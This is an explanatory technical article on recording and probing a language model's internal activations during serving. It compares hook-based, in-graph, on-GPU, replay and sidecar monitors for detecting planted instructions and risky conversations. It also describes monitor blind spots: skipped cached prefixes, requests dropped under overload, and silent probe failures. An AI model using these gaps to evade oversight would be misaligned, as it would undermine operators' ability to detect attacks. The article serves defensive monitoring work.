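# Monitoring a Neural Network's Internal States Without Disturbing It, and the Biases of Partial Observation

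## What it means to observe a network without changing it

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate calculations. Monitoring its internal states means copying some of those intermediate numbers while the network runs and analysing the copies, in the hope of learning something that the input and output alone do not show. Operators of large language models do this to catch instructions that an attacker has planted in a document, to estimate whether the model has invented an answer, or to flag conversations where a mistake would have serious consequences. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that a small classifier working on internal states can flag such conversations with far less computation than a second language model that reads them.

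Copying the numbers can disturb the system, though, and may change its outputs, speed or memory use. The full state is also far too large to copy, so every practical monitor records only a part that somebody chose, and that choice affects what the record seems to show.

### How a transformer processes text

Modern large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The first step replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that may run to several thousand entries. The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream: each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. If $x_t^{\ell}$ is the stream at token position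 $t$ before layer $\ell$, then

$$x_t^{\ell+1} = x_t^{\ell} + a_t^{\ell} + m_t^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $m$ the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small ordinary network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks the next token from those scores.

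Layers only add to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the earlier layers' contributions. This makes it an attractive place to read, although the sum alone does not show what each layer contributed. Elhage and colleagues also note that the individual coordinates have no special standing, because rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A single coordinate's value therefore means little by itself, and useful readings usually combine many coordinates.

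Attention is the part that moves information between token positions. Each layer contains several attention heads, and at every position a head computes three vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to add up the values. Leaving out a scaling factor,

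$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

and one more matrix maps $r_i$ back to the width of the stream. The vector at the word "she" may therefore hold information about a name twenty tokens earlier. Someone who records a single position gets some of what happened elsewhere in the text, with no simple way to tell how much.

Because a token's computation never uses later tokens, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay fixed as the text grows. Serving software stores them in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. It first runs the whole prompt through the network in one pass (the prefill phase), then runs the network once for each new token (the decode phase). *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that during decoding, the current token needs the cached keys and values of its own sequence.

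A server usually processes many sequences at once, in a batch. Each request's cache is huge and keeps changing size, so wasted memory limits how many requests fit in a batch. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents vLLM, a serving program designed around this problem. A monitor that occupies memory on the graphics processor (GPU) leaves less room for the cache.

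### Reading and intervening

An activation is any number or vector that the network computes between input and output. Stream vectors, queries, keys and the numbers inside the MLP are all activations. The network's internal state consists of all the activations, including cached ones, that exist while it processes an input. A site is a place where one can copy activations, such as the output of layer 20. A hook is code attached to a site. It receives the activation when the forward pass (one run of the network's computation) reaches that site.

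A copied vector of 5,000 numbers tells a human reader nothing. The usual way to get a reading out of it is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe takes the vector $h$ from one site and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training on labelled examples sets $w$ and $b$. The monitored model's own weights stay as they are. *LPASS* (2025), which applies probes to language models that look for security flaws in code, gives the example of a probe that predicts how many lines a piece of code has.

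Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. AUROC does not depend on how rare positives are, which makes probes easier to compare but can mislead anyone planning to deploy one. A probe that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests will have a high AUROC. But if one request in 10,000 is an attack, the probe will raise more than a hundred false alarms for each attack it catches.

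Observation reads a network's activations without changing them. An intervention deliberately changes an activation, either to see what follows or to push the model's behaviour in some direction. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM that supports both. Its "passive programming" saves selected states and leaves the generated text alone, while its "active programming" alters the states, for instance by adding a vector that makes the model follow instructions more closely. The distinction is clear for the network but less clear for the whole service. If an operator cuts off a response whenever a probe fires, users get different text even though nobody changed an activation.

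Reading a network's activity can show that information is present at a site, but not that the network uses it there. A simulation in *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) illustrates the difference. The researchers took an artificial network of 100 neurons, trained to hold two bits in memory, and added 100 more. Roughly 20 of the new neurons vary with the stored bits, but the weights that would carry their activity back into the memory are all zero. The researchers read the memory from these redundant neurons with a linear regression fitted to 1,000 data points, so a recording would show two populations that both track the bits. To tell them apart, the researchers stimulated each population in turn, using one short pulse for the original neurons and repeated pulses for the redundant ones.

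### Where the practice came from

Interest in hidden layers is older than the current models. Lippincott (2018), in *Portable, layer-wise task performance monitoring for NLP models*, cites a 1989 magazine article, "What's hidden in the hidden layers?". The word "probe" in its present sense comes from Alain and Bengio (2016). In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, they fitted a linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points. They insisted that the probes must never influence the model. They were concerned with training, where the probe's error signal could flow back and adjust the network's own weights, and they blocked that path.

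Some early layers of their larger network, Inception v3, had a few million features each, so a single probe on one of them would have taken more storage than all the network's parameters. For those layers, they fit the probe on a fixed random subset of the features.

Lippincott listed "minimal invasiveness" first among the priorities for the Vivisect toolkit, meaning that researchers should hardly have to alter their code. The user supplies two functions that determine which operations to monitor and when, and a separate server does the analysis. Taylor and Kriegeskorte (2023) aimed for completeness with *TorchLens*, a package that records every intermediate operation of a model written with the PyTorch programming library. To catch "silent errors", such as saving an array with the right shape but the wrong values, the package can recompute the later steps from the saved activations and compare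 the result with the model's true output.

Newer tools such as vLLM Hook and DMI-Lib, Yu and colleagues' recorder, can run inside servers that handle live traffic. A recorder can still cause problems there, even if it leaves the weights alone and needs only a few lines of code.

"Shadow tracking" is a natural name for such monitoring, but it has no settled technical meaning. It could sensibly mean analysing a separate copy of the network's state, either captured live or recomputed later from the recorded tokens, without ever writing anything back. Engineers also use "shadow" for related ideas. The "CPU shadow process" in *ZOCheck* (2026) maintains a second copy of a model during training, by replaying a log of the updates, in order to save backups.

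### Same function, same numbers, same service

A claim that a monitor is non-intrusive can mean at least three different things, and they come apart in practice.

The easiest standard to meet is that the monitored network computes the same mathematical function as before. A hook that copies a vector and passes the original along does this by design, and one can confirm it by reading the code. Ko and colleagues appear to promise this when they say that passive programming keeps "the model generation intact."

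A stricter requirement is that the outputs match bit for bit. This is harder because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on how the software performs the calculation. Many models store numbers in a 16-bit format called bf16, in which values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so 1.003 is rounded to 1. To save time, compilers merge several operations into one and may keep the intermediate results at 32 bits. A hook inside a merged operation forces the software to write the intermediate result to memory in the 16-bit format, which adds a rounding step that the unmonitored model lacks.

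Yu and colleagues checked this site by site on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Hooks on the residual stream, the MLP, the attention values and the final scores left the output identical to the last bit. Hooks on the queries and keys changed it in bf16, and the change disappeared when the model ran at 32 bits. The code only ever copied. A difference this small usually has no visible effect, but where two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores it can tip the choice, and the text then continues differently. (Two unmonitored runs can also differ, which complicates any check.)

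A monitor can also affect how long users wait and how many of them the machine can serve at once. Yu and colleagues measured version 0 of the vLLM Hook plug-in at a very light load of one request per second. The median wait for the first token was 152 to 252 milliseconds with the monitor and 12 to 34 without it. Each hook made the computation wait while a copy went to the main processor's memory. It also prevented the GPU from replaying a prerecorded sequence of operations (a CUDA graph), which accounts for much of the speed of modern serving. These figures should not be used to judge the current version, because Ko and colleagues rebuilt the plug-in so that version 1 preserves CUDA graphs by default. They report that it adds only a small decoding overhead.

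Monitoring also uses memory, which limits how many requests a GPU can process at once. On a GPU with 80 GB, in the compiled mode that servers prefer, Yu and colleagues could serve Qwen3-14B in batches of up to 124 requests without monitoring and 116 with their own recorder, a loss of about 6%. Hugging Face's software, another common way of running these models, has a built-in extraction option that keeps the internal states until the whole batch has finished. In Yu and colleagues' tests, this option ran out of memory at a batch size of 64.

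A recorder can change some bits without changing the function the network computes, and it can reduce the operator's capacity even when every bit stays the same. How much each failure matters depends on the job. A researcher who analyses saved conversations overnight can tolerate a tenfold slowdown but may care a great deal about exact numbers. A company that monitors live traffic can probably tolerate small numerical differences but not a large slowdown.

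### Why observation is partial

Take a hypothetical model with 40 layers and a residual stream 5,000 numbers wide, stored at 2 bytes per number. Recording the stream once per layer produces

$$40 \times 5{,}000 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 0.4 \text{ MB per token.}$$

A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so the record is some 100,000 times larger than the text. At 10,000 tokens per second, which a busy server can reach, the stream alone produces 4 GB per second, or about 350 terabytes a day. Recording seven sites of the same width in each layer raises this to 28 GB per second.

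Those proportions are realistic. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, with seven hooks in each, 280 in all.

Even seven such sites leave a lot out. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so recording the hypothetical model's neurons would add 1.6 MB per token. The number of attention weights per token grows with the length of the text. With 40 heads per layer, the thousandth token of a conversation has 1.6 million attention weights, which would add another 3.2 MB.

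The link between the GPU and the rest of the computer sets a hard limit on how much activation data can leave the GPU. In ordinary text generation, DMI-Lib kept up with seven hooks per layer and increased running time by 0.4% to 6.8%. Yu and colleagues then switched on 325 hooks, including those for attention weights, in tests that only processed prompts, the stage when activations appear fastest. Running time rose by 575% to 726%, and a larger buffer only delayed the congestion. Letting the software skip some of the requests reduced the overhead in one such test from 692% to 56%.

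A monitor's designer therefore has to choose which sites, token positions and requests to record. An example configuration from Ko and colleagues for detecting planted instructions lists 41 attention heads, all in layers 6 to 19, and keeps the query only at the last token. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, however, reports that a probe evaluated at every generated token separates a model's future behaviours better than a single reading does.

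These reductions multiply. Recording one layer of the hypothetical model, at the last of 500 tokens, for one request in 100, keeps one part in two million of the residual stream and lowers the data rate from 4 GB to 2 KB per second.

Analysis narrows the data further after the vectors are copied. Few people store raw vectors for long. Vivisect kept only its final scores, and vLLM Hook can reduce the captured vectors to their mean or their length. Later analysis can't use anything the summary leaves out, just as it can't use a layer that nobody recorded.

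### Bias and random error

An estimate from partial records can be wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. Random sampling error comes from the luck of which cases landed in the record. Sampling bias is a systematic gap between what the recorded part shows and what is true of the whole. For an average over $n$ independently recorded requests, the expected squared error splits into

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta_n - \theta)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

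where $\theta$ is the true value, $\hat\theta_n$ the estimate, $b$ the bias and $\sigma^2$ the variance among recorded requests. More data shrinks the second term and does nothing to the first.

Suppose 2% of requests are attacks. The recorder skips requests when it is overloaded, and attacks tend to come in bursts that overload it, so it captures half of the harmless requests but only a quarter of the attacks. Attacks then make up about 1% of the record, half the true rate. The standard error of this estimate is roughly 0.3 percentage points with 1,000 recorded requests and 0.03 with 100,000. An operator who looked only at the margin of error would therefore trust the estimate from the larger record more, even though it is still wrong by the same factor of two.

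What produces the bias is a link between a request's inclusion probability $\pi$, the chance that the monitor records it, and the quantity $y$ that the operator wants to average:

$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\pi, y)}{\mathbb{E}[\pi]}$$

In the example, $y$ is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise, and the formula gives a bias of minus one percentage point. If $y$ is unrelated to whether a request is recorded, the bias is zero, however small the recorded share. A random 1% of requests can therefore give a sound estimate when a 90% record fails because the missing 10% contains the attacks.

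Requests are the easiest thing to sample well, because an operator can choose them at random with known probabilities. People rarely choose layers or token positions that way. They pick layer 20 because a probe worked well there, or the last token because it is convenient. Recording ten million more requests at layer 20 makes estimates about that layer more precise, but it will not reveal any relevant computation that happens at layer 30.

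## Ways to copy the internal state

An activation exists on the GPU only briefly before the software reuses its memory. A monitor has to copy or analyse it in that time, or have a model recompute it later. The choice greatly affects speed. In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) read and edited one language model's activations with several tools. Throughput fell by less than 6% with their own system and by at least 85% with two popular research libraries.

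### Hooks in PyTorch

Developers write most open language models in PyTorch, which builds a network out of modules. A module might be one attention block, one MLP or a whole layer. To record a module's output, a researcher registers a callback, a Python function that PyTorch calls each time the module finishes. The callback receives the module's input and output and copies whatever the researcher wants into main memory. The forward pass continues once the callback returns.

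Copying activations with hooks takes a few lines of code and works on nearly any model, but the callbacks run only before or after a module runs. Suppose an MLP's code multiplies by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by another matrix. A hook on the MLP can copy its input and output vectors, but hooks can't copy the activations of the neurons in between unless the developers made the middle step its own module.

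NNsight, a Python library for tracing a model's run, gives researchers similar freedom. TransformerLens goes further by replacing the model with its own implementation, which has hooks built in. Yu and colleagues consider this approach unsuitable for production. It also means the activations come from different code than the code that serves users.

A hook can't copy numbers that the GPU never writes to its main memory, and attention weights are the main example. Fast attention code such as FlashAttention processes the keys in small blocks. It holds each block's weights in on-chip memory, uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values, and then discards them. A researcher who wants the full table of weights has to switch to slower attention code, or save the queries and keys and recompute the weights.

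PyTorch hooks suit someone who analyses saved texts on their own machine and doesn't yet know which sites matter. They are usually too slow for a live server.

### Why callbacks and waiting copies are slow

The main processor (CPU) normally queues operations while the GPU is still busy with earlier ones, so the GPU always has work waiting. A synchronous copy makes the CPU wait for the GPU to compute the activation and for the data to reach main memory before queuing the next operation. Meanwhile, the GPU runs out of work. With a hook on each of 40 layers, this happens 40 times per decoding step.

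Callbacks cause a delay even if they copy nothing. One forward pass consists of hundreds of small GPU programs called kernels. In "eager" execution, Python launches them one by one, and during decoding many kernels are so short that launching them takes much of the time. Serving engines therefore record the whole sequence once, as a CUDA graph with fixed memory addresses and array shapes, and then replay it with a single command, without running any Python.

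The recording doesn't include Python callbacks because they aren't kernels. The engine either goes back to launching kernels one at a time, or replays the graph and silently skips the callback.

Yu and colleagues ran a small experiment that happens to separate the two delays. They gave Qwen3-1.7B a batch of 64 prompts, each 128 tokens long, and let it generate ten tokens per prompt. The percentages are the extra time compared with an unmonitored run.

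| Method | Waits for copies? | Loses graph replay? | Prefill | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's extraction option | yes | no | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| DMI-Lib with its GPU buffer removed | hardly | yes | 21.6% | 63.7% |
| PyTorch hooks | yes | yes | 114.4% | 116.7% |
| DMI-Lib | no | no | 1.4% | 5.1% |

In prefill the GPU processes 8,192 tokens at once, and waiting for that much data to be copied roughly doubles the time. A decoding step processes only 64 tokens, so the copies are 128 times smaller and losing graph replay matters more. Copying is therefore the main concern for workloads that only process prompts, such as scoring documents. For a chatbot that writes long answers, keeping the graph is probably more important.

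### Plug-ins for serving engines

Some serving engines, such as vLLM, have their own way to extract activations. Its advantage over a bare PyTorch hook is that the engine already tracks which request each row of the batch belongs to.

vLLM Hook, the plug-in for vLLM, works from a configuration file. The operator names the model, the layers or attention heads to record, and the token positions. When vLLM starts, it loads a "worker" into the process that drives the GPU. In passive programming, the worker saves the selected states during the forward pass, and an optional "analyzer" turns them into a score afterwards. Ko and colleagues supply workers for the hidden states of chosen layers and for queries and keys, plus one for steering.

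One of their analyzers checks for planted instructions. Fast attention code discards the attention weights, so the analyzer recomputes them for a few selected heads from the saved queries and keys. It then divides the attention on the operator's instruction by the total attention on the instruction and the user's text. A low ratio suggests an attack. Another applies a probe to the last prompt token before an AI agent's next step to estimate the chance that the step follows an instruction hidden in a tool's output.

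Version 0 of the plug-in had both delays, so the first token took 10 to 15 times as long as normal in Yu and colleagues' test, and each later token took 5 to 8 times as long. Version 1 sets aside fixed buffers for each layer and makes the copy part of the recorded graph. It still supports callbacks, but only in eager mode. Ko and colleagues give no number for the remaining overhead, so an operator would have to measure it.

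TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving engine, has a debugging feature that can output a fairly flexible choice of internal tensors, but the engine copies them to main memory synchronously at every step. With output turned on for every layer's hidden states, Qwen3-4B took 9.3 milliseconds per generated token at one request per second. Yu and colleagues compare this with 4.5 milliseconds for vLLM without monitoring, but vLLM is a different engine, so some of the gap may not be due to monitoring.

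A plug-in makes sense for an operator who already runs the engine it works with and needs only what the plug-in exposes. But it ties the monitor to that engine, so an operator who later moves from vLLM to TensorRT-LLM has to rebuild the recording part.

### DMI-Lib: copying inside the execution graph

DMI-Lib, a recorder by Yu and colleagues, copies the internal state in two steps. During the forward pass, it makes a fast copy from one part of GPU memory to another, which runs as one more kernel in the recorded graph. Afterwards, it makes the slow copy to main memory while the GPU keeps working.

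1. Before the engine records its graph, DMI-Lib inserts a small module called a HookPoint at each chosen site. A new site takes two lines of code and can be anywhere in the model's PyTorch code, including the middle of a module.
2. Before each forward pass, the CPU makes a list of what is about to arrive. The serving software already knows which HookPoints will fire, in which order and for which requests, so DMI-Lib can queue the request IDs, token ranges and array shapes in advance.
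3. When the forward pass reaches a HookPoint, a kernel copies the activation into a ring buffer on the GPU. This is a fixed block of memory that the kernel fills from start to end and then reuses from the start, once the old contents have left. The original activation goes on through the network, although storing it can affect rounding at a few sites.
4. As soon as the copy is complete, the kernel posts a 64-byte note with the position and length of the data and a flag that marks it as ready. The notes have a much smaller ring of their own, in memory that the CPU can check cheaply.
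5. A thread on the CPU keeps checking for new notes. Once enough data has piled up, or a time limit has passed, the thread moves a whole batch of activations to main memory in one asynchronous transfer.
6. DMI-Lib matches each activation with the next entry in the queue of request IDs, restores its shape, cuts it into one piece per request and sends the pieces to a database.

In this sequence, the GPU doesn't have to wait for the CPU unless the ring buffer fills up. The hypothetical 40-layer model from the previous section produced 28 GB per second from seven sites per layer. At that rate, the 2 GB ring that Yu and colleagues used in their memory tests would fill in about 70 milliseconds if nothing drained it. Once the ring is full, DMI-Lib has to delay the forward pass or leave some requests out of the record.

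Joining the request IDs later keeps the forward pass fast, but the match relies on the activations and the queue staying in the same order. A mismatch would attach one user's activations to another user's request. In *Language Model Security Modules*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that refuses a request when a probe on the model's activations fires. A busy server constantly replaces finished requests in the batch with new ones. In one test, they deliberately introduced a similar mistake by tying the probe's running state to the batch row instead of the request, and not clearing it when a new request arrived. This changed 904 of 1,704 decisions, and in 878 of those the server released a response that it would have refused with correct bookkeeping.

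DMI-Lib can copy almost anything that exists as an array in the model's PyTorch code. It currently works with Hugging Face's software and vLLM. It can copy attention weights only if the operator switches to slower attention code, as Yu and colleagues did to examine individual heads in Qwen3-0.6B.

#### Measured overhead

The main tests ran on an Nvidia H100 with 80 GB of memory, using Hugging Face's software and 500 requests from two collections of chatbot conversations, ShareGPT and WildChat. The models were Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. With seven hooks per layer, or 224 to 280 in all, the overheads were:

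- DMI-Lib: 0.4–6.8%, with an average of 3.6%
- PyTorch hooks: 34.0–59.8%, with an average of 46.9%
- NNsight: 54.1–71.2%, with an average of 62.3%

NNsight also ran out of memory on Qwen3-14B at a batch size of 64. Recording less helped somewhat, but with one hook per layer and two more at the end of the network, its overhead was still 21.4–57.2%, compared with 1.0–3.3% for DMI-Lib. The best alternative to DMI-Lib in this test was a version of Hugging Face's generation loop that Yu and colleagues rewrote by hand to extract the states after each step. Its overhead was 20.0–42.5%.

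Large models often run on several GPUs. In that case, DMI-Lib gives each GPU its own ring buffer and labels the pieces of copied state so that an analyst can put them together later. With Qwen3-14B spread over up to four GPUs, the overhead was 1.7–3.3%.

To test live serving, Yu and colleagues sent requests to vLLM at rates from 1 to 256 per second, for 30 seconds at a time, and recorded the hidden states of every layer. DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per generated token at rates up to 16 requests per second. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. They report an average increase of about 6% under "moderate" load, which may not hold for servers running near their limit.

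The comparisons above used an in-memory database. In a separate run on Qwen3-4B, writing to a database on disk increased the total time from 384 to 403 seconds, about 5%.

Yu and colleagues measured their own system, and no one else seems to have tested it. Other groups have tested the slower designs and got even worse results for callbacks. Zhang and colleagues ran a probe on Qwen3-4B through a Python hook in vLLM, which cut the server's throughput by 51–65%. In Blum and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, NNsight and TransformerLens cut throughput by 85–99.8%.

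The different baselines probably explain much of the gap. Yu and colleagues compared PyTorch hooks and NNsight with plain Hugging Face software, whereas the other two groups used vLLM, which loses more speed when a callback disables its optimisations. This makes it hard to rank tools by percentages from different papers. Zhang and colleagues and Blum and colleagues also had their own systems to promote. Still, all three groups found that callbacks slow the model considerably and that kernels inside the graph add little delay, and a clear mechanism explains the difference.

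DMI-Lib is a good choice for someone who needs raw vectors from many sites while a server handles real traffic, for example to collect training data for probes. It is more than an operator needs to get a single score per request.

### Computing the reading on the GPU

If the GPU applies the probe itself, only the score has to leave it, and the link to main memory stops being a bottleneck.

A probe adds very little arithmetic. A model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 16 billion operations to process one token, while a linear probe on a 4,096-number vector needs about 8,000, or two million times fewer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) similarly estimates that probes use about a million times less computation than medium-sized language models that do the same monitoring about equally well. The difference is this large only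 because the probe reuses activations that the monitored model has to compute anyway.

Zhang and colleagues built such a system inside vLLM. A kernel in the recorded graph copies the chosen activation into a fixed buffer on the GPU. Before the model computes its scores for the next token, a second kernel applies the probe and updates the running result for each request. If the result crosses a threshold, the kernel can end the response immediately, without involving the CPU.

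On Qwen3-4B, with batches of 1, 32 and 128 requests, the server kept at least 96.4% of its normal throughput. The relative slowdown was smaller for larger models, because the probe's work hardly grows with model size. For models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and batches of 32, the server kept 98.6–99.4% of its throughput.

How much a monitor slows the model depends heavily on where its calculations run. One monitor tracks 15 features that a separate tool had learned to extract from the model's activations. Evaluating these features on the GPU reduced throughput by less than 4%. When the CPU evaluated them instead, throughput at a batch size of 128 fell to 22% of normal, because fetching each value forced the CPU and GPU to wait for each other.

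OrigaMI takes a similar approach but makes it easier to add new monitors. A developer specifies the layers, the kind of site and the calculation, and a compiler inserts the kernels into vLLM's graph. Blum and colleagues tried nine applications, some that only read activations and some that changed them, on models with 8 to 123 billion parameters. Throughput fell by 1.84% on average. The operator can choose which applications act on which requests, and can switch one off in microseconds. Without this feature, changing the set of monitors requires restarting the server to record a new graph, which took 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B.

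They also found a way to get attention weights out of fast attention code. As the code works through the keys block by block, each key's share of the attention so far can only shrink, because every new key takes some of the total. The kernel can therefore safely discard a key's weight once its share falls below a threshold $\tau$. The final weights at each position sum to one, so at most $1/\tau$ of them can exceed the threshold. With $\tau = 0.01$, a head keeps at most 100 weights per token, however long the text is. On Llama-3.1-8B with prompts of 16,000 tokens, this method reduced throughput by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% for computing the weights a second time.

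Heavier analysis soon takes substantial time and memory, even on the GPU. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts an activation into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. In Blum and colleagues' tests, running one on a single layer increased the time per token by 2.6–9.1%, and running them on five layers increased it by 13.5–42.8%. On a 70-billion-parameter model, five autoencoders took up 11.5 GB on each GPU, leaving less memory for the key-value cache.

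#### Silent failures and missing positions

A monitor inside the graph can fail without any visible sign. Wei, Liu and colleagues built one for SGLang, another serving engine, in *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026). They could leave a probe of one layer switched on permanently, with overhead too small to distinguish from the server's normal variation. But in earlier versions, one probe overwrote its own records from other layers, one read memory that contained leftover data, and one was on a code path the model never used. Each time, the experiment ended normally and produced plausible numbers. Wei and colleagues now check first whether a probe has covered what it should, then whether the size of its values makes sense, and only then whether the values are correct.

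Zhang and colleagues guard against missed readings during operation. Their capture kernel writes the current step number next to the activation. If that number doesn't match the expected one, the system treats the reading as missing and refuses the request instead of using an old value.

Live recordings miss some activations because the server never computes them. When many requests start with the same text, such as an operator's standing instructions, the engine can reuse the cached keys and values from an earlier request. It then skips the forward pass for those token positions, so there is no residual stream to copy. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by reading the prompt only at its last token, which vLLM always computes. A monitor that averages over all prompt tokens would, without warning, average over different parts of the text depending on what was in the cache.

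Computing the reading on the GPU is the natural choice when the measurement is already chosen and the result is needed while the model is still generating text. The drawback is that the vectors aren't saved, so a better probe trained later can't be applied to past traffic.

### Replaying the text later

An operator can also record only the tokens and later run them through a second copy of the same model, with as many hooks as the analyst likes. The answer's tokens are already known, so the second copy doesn't have to generate anything and can process the whole conversation in one pass, as it does with a prompt.

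Replay takes very little storage. For the hypothetical server from the previous section, a day's text takes up about 3.5 GB, compared with about 350 TB for the residual stream. The analyst can also decide afterwards which sites to look at, instead of guessing in advance that layer 20 will matter. If the replay runs on separate machines, it doesn't slow down the live service.

This method requires another forward pass for every conversation, and a further one each time somebody wants a site that they didn't save. When the states are needed repeatedly, recording them once can take less compute. Yu and colleagues, for example, saved the hidden states of Qwen3-8B once and used them to train smaller models with 9, 18 and 24 layers to imitate it, instead of running Qwen3-8B again for each.

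Replay cannot stop a response that the user has already received. It needs the exact weights and tokens of the original run, and even then the recomputed numbers may differ slightly from the originals. It can also miss faults in the live system. Wei and colleagues describe an incident in June 2026 in which a cache on one of their production servers became corrupted. The model kept generating text and the serving software raised no alarm, but AI agents that relied on the server began failing at their tasks. A replay would have computed a new, uncorrupted cache from the same tokens, so the activations would probably have looked normal.

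Replay is often the simplest option for research, audits and investigating individual incidents. It also works well with a live probe. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using probes as a first filter that takes little compute and passes suspicious cases on to more compute-intensive analysis, which could include replay. However, an analyst who replays only flagged conversations will learn nothing about the attacks that the probe missed.

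### Monitoring a sidecar model

A sidecar is a different, usually smaller model that reads the same text as the main one. The monitor uses the sidecar's activations and leaves the main model alone. This works even when the operator can use the main model only through another company's interface and can't access its activations.

The best-documented case is a detector for personal data that the interpretability company Goodfire developed with the Japanese technology group Rakuten. The source is Goodfire's account of its own product, *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages in English and Japanese before its AI agents processed them further. Missing a piece of personal data was worse than raising a false alarm.

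The sidecar, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message in chunks of up to 128 tokens, and the monitor takes the residual stream after layer 12 at every token. A sparse autoencoder translates each vector into 32,768 possible features, of which only a few are active. A classifier then labels the token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none. Goodfire trained the classifier entirely on made-up messages to protect customers' privacy. A probe that used the activations directly, without the autoencoder, did noticeably worse on Rakuten's real data.

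Goodfire reports an F1 score of 96% for the probe. F1 combines the share of personal data that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. When Goodfire instead prompted the same Llama model to find the personal data, the score was 51%. Large commercial models did about as well as the probe, but GPT-5 Mini cost 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 cost 500 times as much.

The comparison of 96% with 51% favours the probe, because it had learned from labelled examples of exactly this task, whereas the prompted model had only its instructions. Goodfire also trained a much smaller language model, DeBERTa, directly on the task. The measure that mattered most to Rakuten was the share of personal data found. On that measure, DeBERTa matched the probe when a detection had to mark an item's exact boundaries and beat it when marking half the item was enough. Goodfire acknowledges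 this and argues that the probe's benefit comes with further tasks. Once the sidecar is running, an additional probe adds almost no computation, while an additional fine-tuned model needs its own.

The sidecar needs a full forward pass of its own, so it loses most of the compute saved by reusing the main model's activations. Running an 8-billion-parameter sidecar adds little compute if the main model is very large, but a noticeable amount if the main model is of similar size.

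The more serious limitation is that a sidecar's activations contain no information about the internal state of the model that answered. This didn't matter for Rakuten, because whether a message contains a phone number depends only on the message. But whether a model has invented an answer, or is about to follow an instruction planted in a document, depends partly on the model. A sidecar might resist a planted instruction that the main model obeys, and a probe on the sidecar couldn't detect the difference. At best, the probe can flag the text as the kind that often causes trouble. Finding out what happened inside the main model requires copying its activations or running that same model again.

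## Checking that the observation did not change the computation

Live copying may alter the computation, and a replay may produce slightly different activations from the original run. To detect such changes, an operator first needs to know the noise floor, which is how much the numbers differ between two unmonitored runs.

### Why a hook that only copies can change the numbers

Computers round the result of almost every calculation, so the order of additions can affect a sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16, where the gap between neighbouring values just above 1 is about 0.008. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to about 1.008. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds back to 1.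 At 32 bits, both orders give the same result.

The number of roundings can also change. Suppose a model applies an operation $f$ and then an operation $g$, and let $R$ stand for rounding to bf16. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, compare two ways to compute the result:

$$R(g(R(f(x)))) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R(g(f(x)))$$

Two operations that run as separate kernels store the intermediate result $f(x)$ as bf16, but a compiler that fuses them into one kernel keeps $f(x)$ at 32 bits. A hook that copies $f(x)$ can undo this fusion, so that $f(x)$ is stored as bf16 again. The copied vector is then correct for the monitored run, but later activations may differ slightly from those of an unmonitored run.

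Fusion can also change the order of additions. Many models use a step called RMSNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard size, and PyTorch runs it in bf16 as eight kernels in sequence. *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?* (2026) describes a single-kernel version that summed the squares in a different order and rounded at different points. To make the two versions agree bit for bit, the developers had to restore PyTorch's order and insert "rounding fences", instructions that force rounding wherever PyTorch rounds. *Sol-H3* (2026), on speeding up the MiniMax-H3 model, reports that merging arithmetic steps could change the bits, while rearranging data in memory did not. Copying a vector doesn't change them either, unless it interrupts a fused calculation.

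The site-by-site check that Yu and colleagues ran on Qwen3-0.6B, using vLLM, gave these results:

| Site of the hook | Output in bf16 | Output at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Token IDs | identical | identical |
| Queries and keys | differs | identical |
| Values, head results and attention output | identical | identical |
| MLP input, intermediate activations and output | identical | identical |
| Final normalisation and final scores | identical | identical |
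| Attention scores and weights | not accessible | not accessible |

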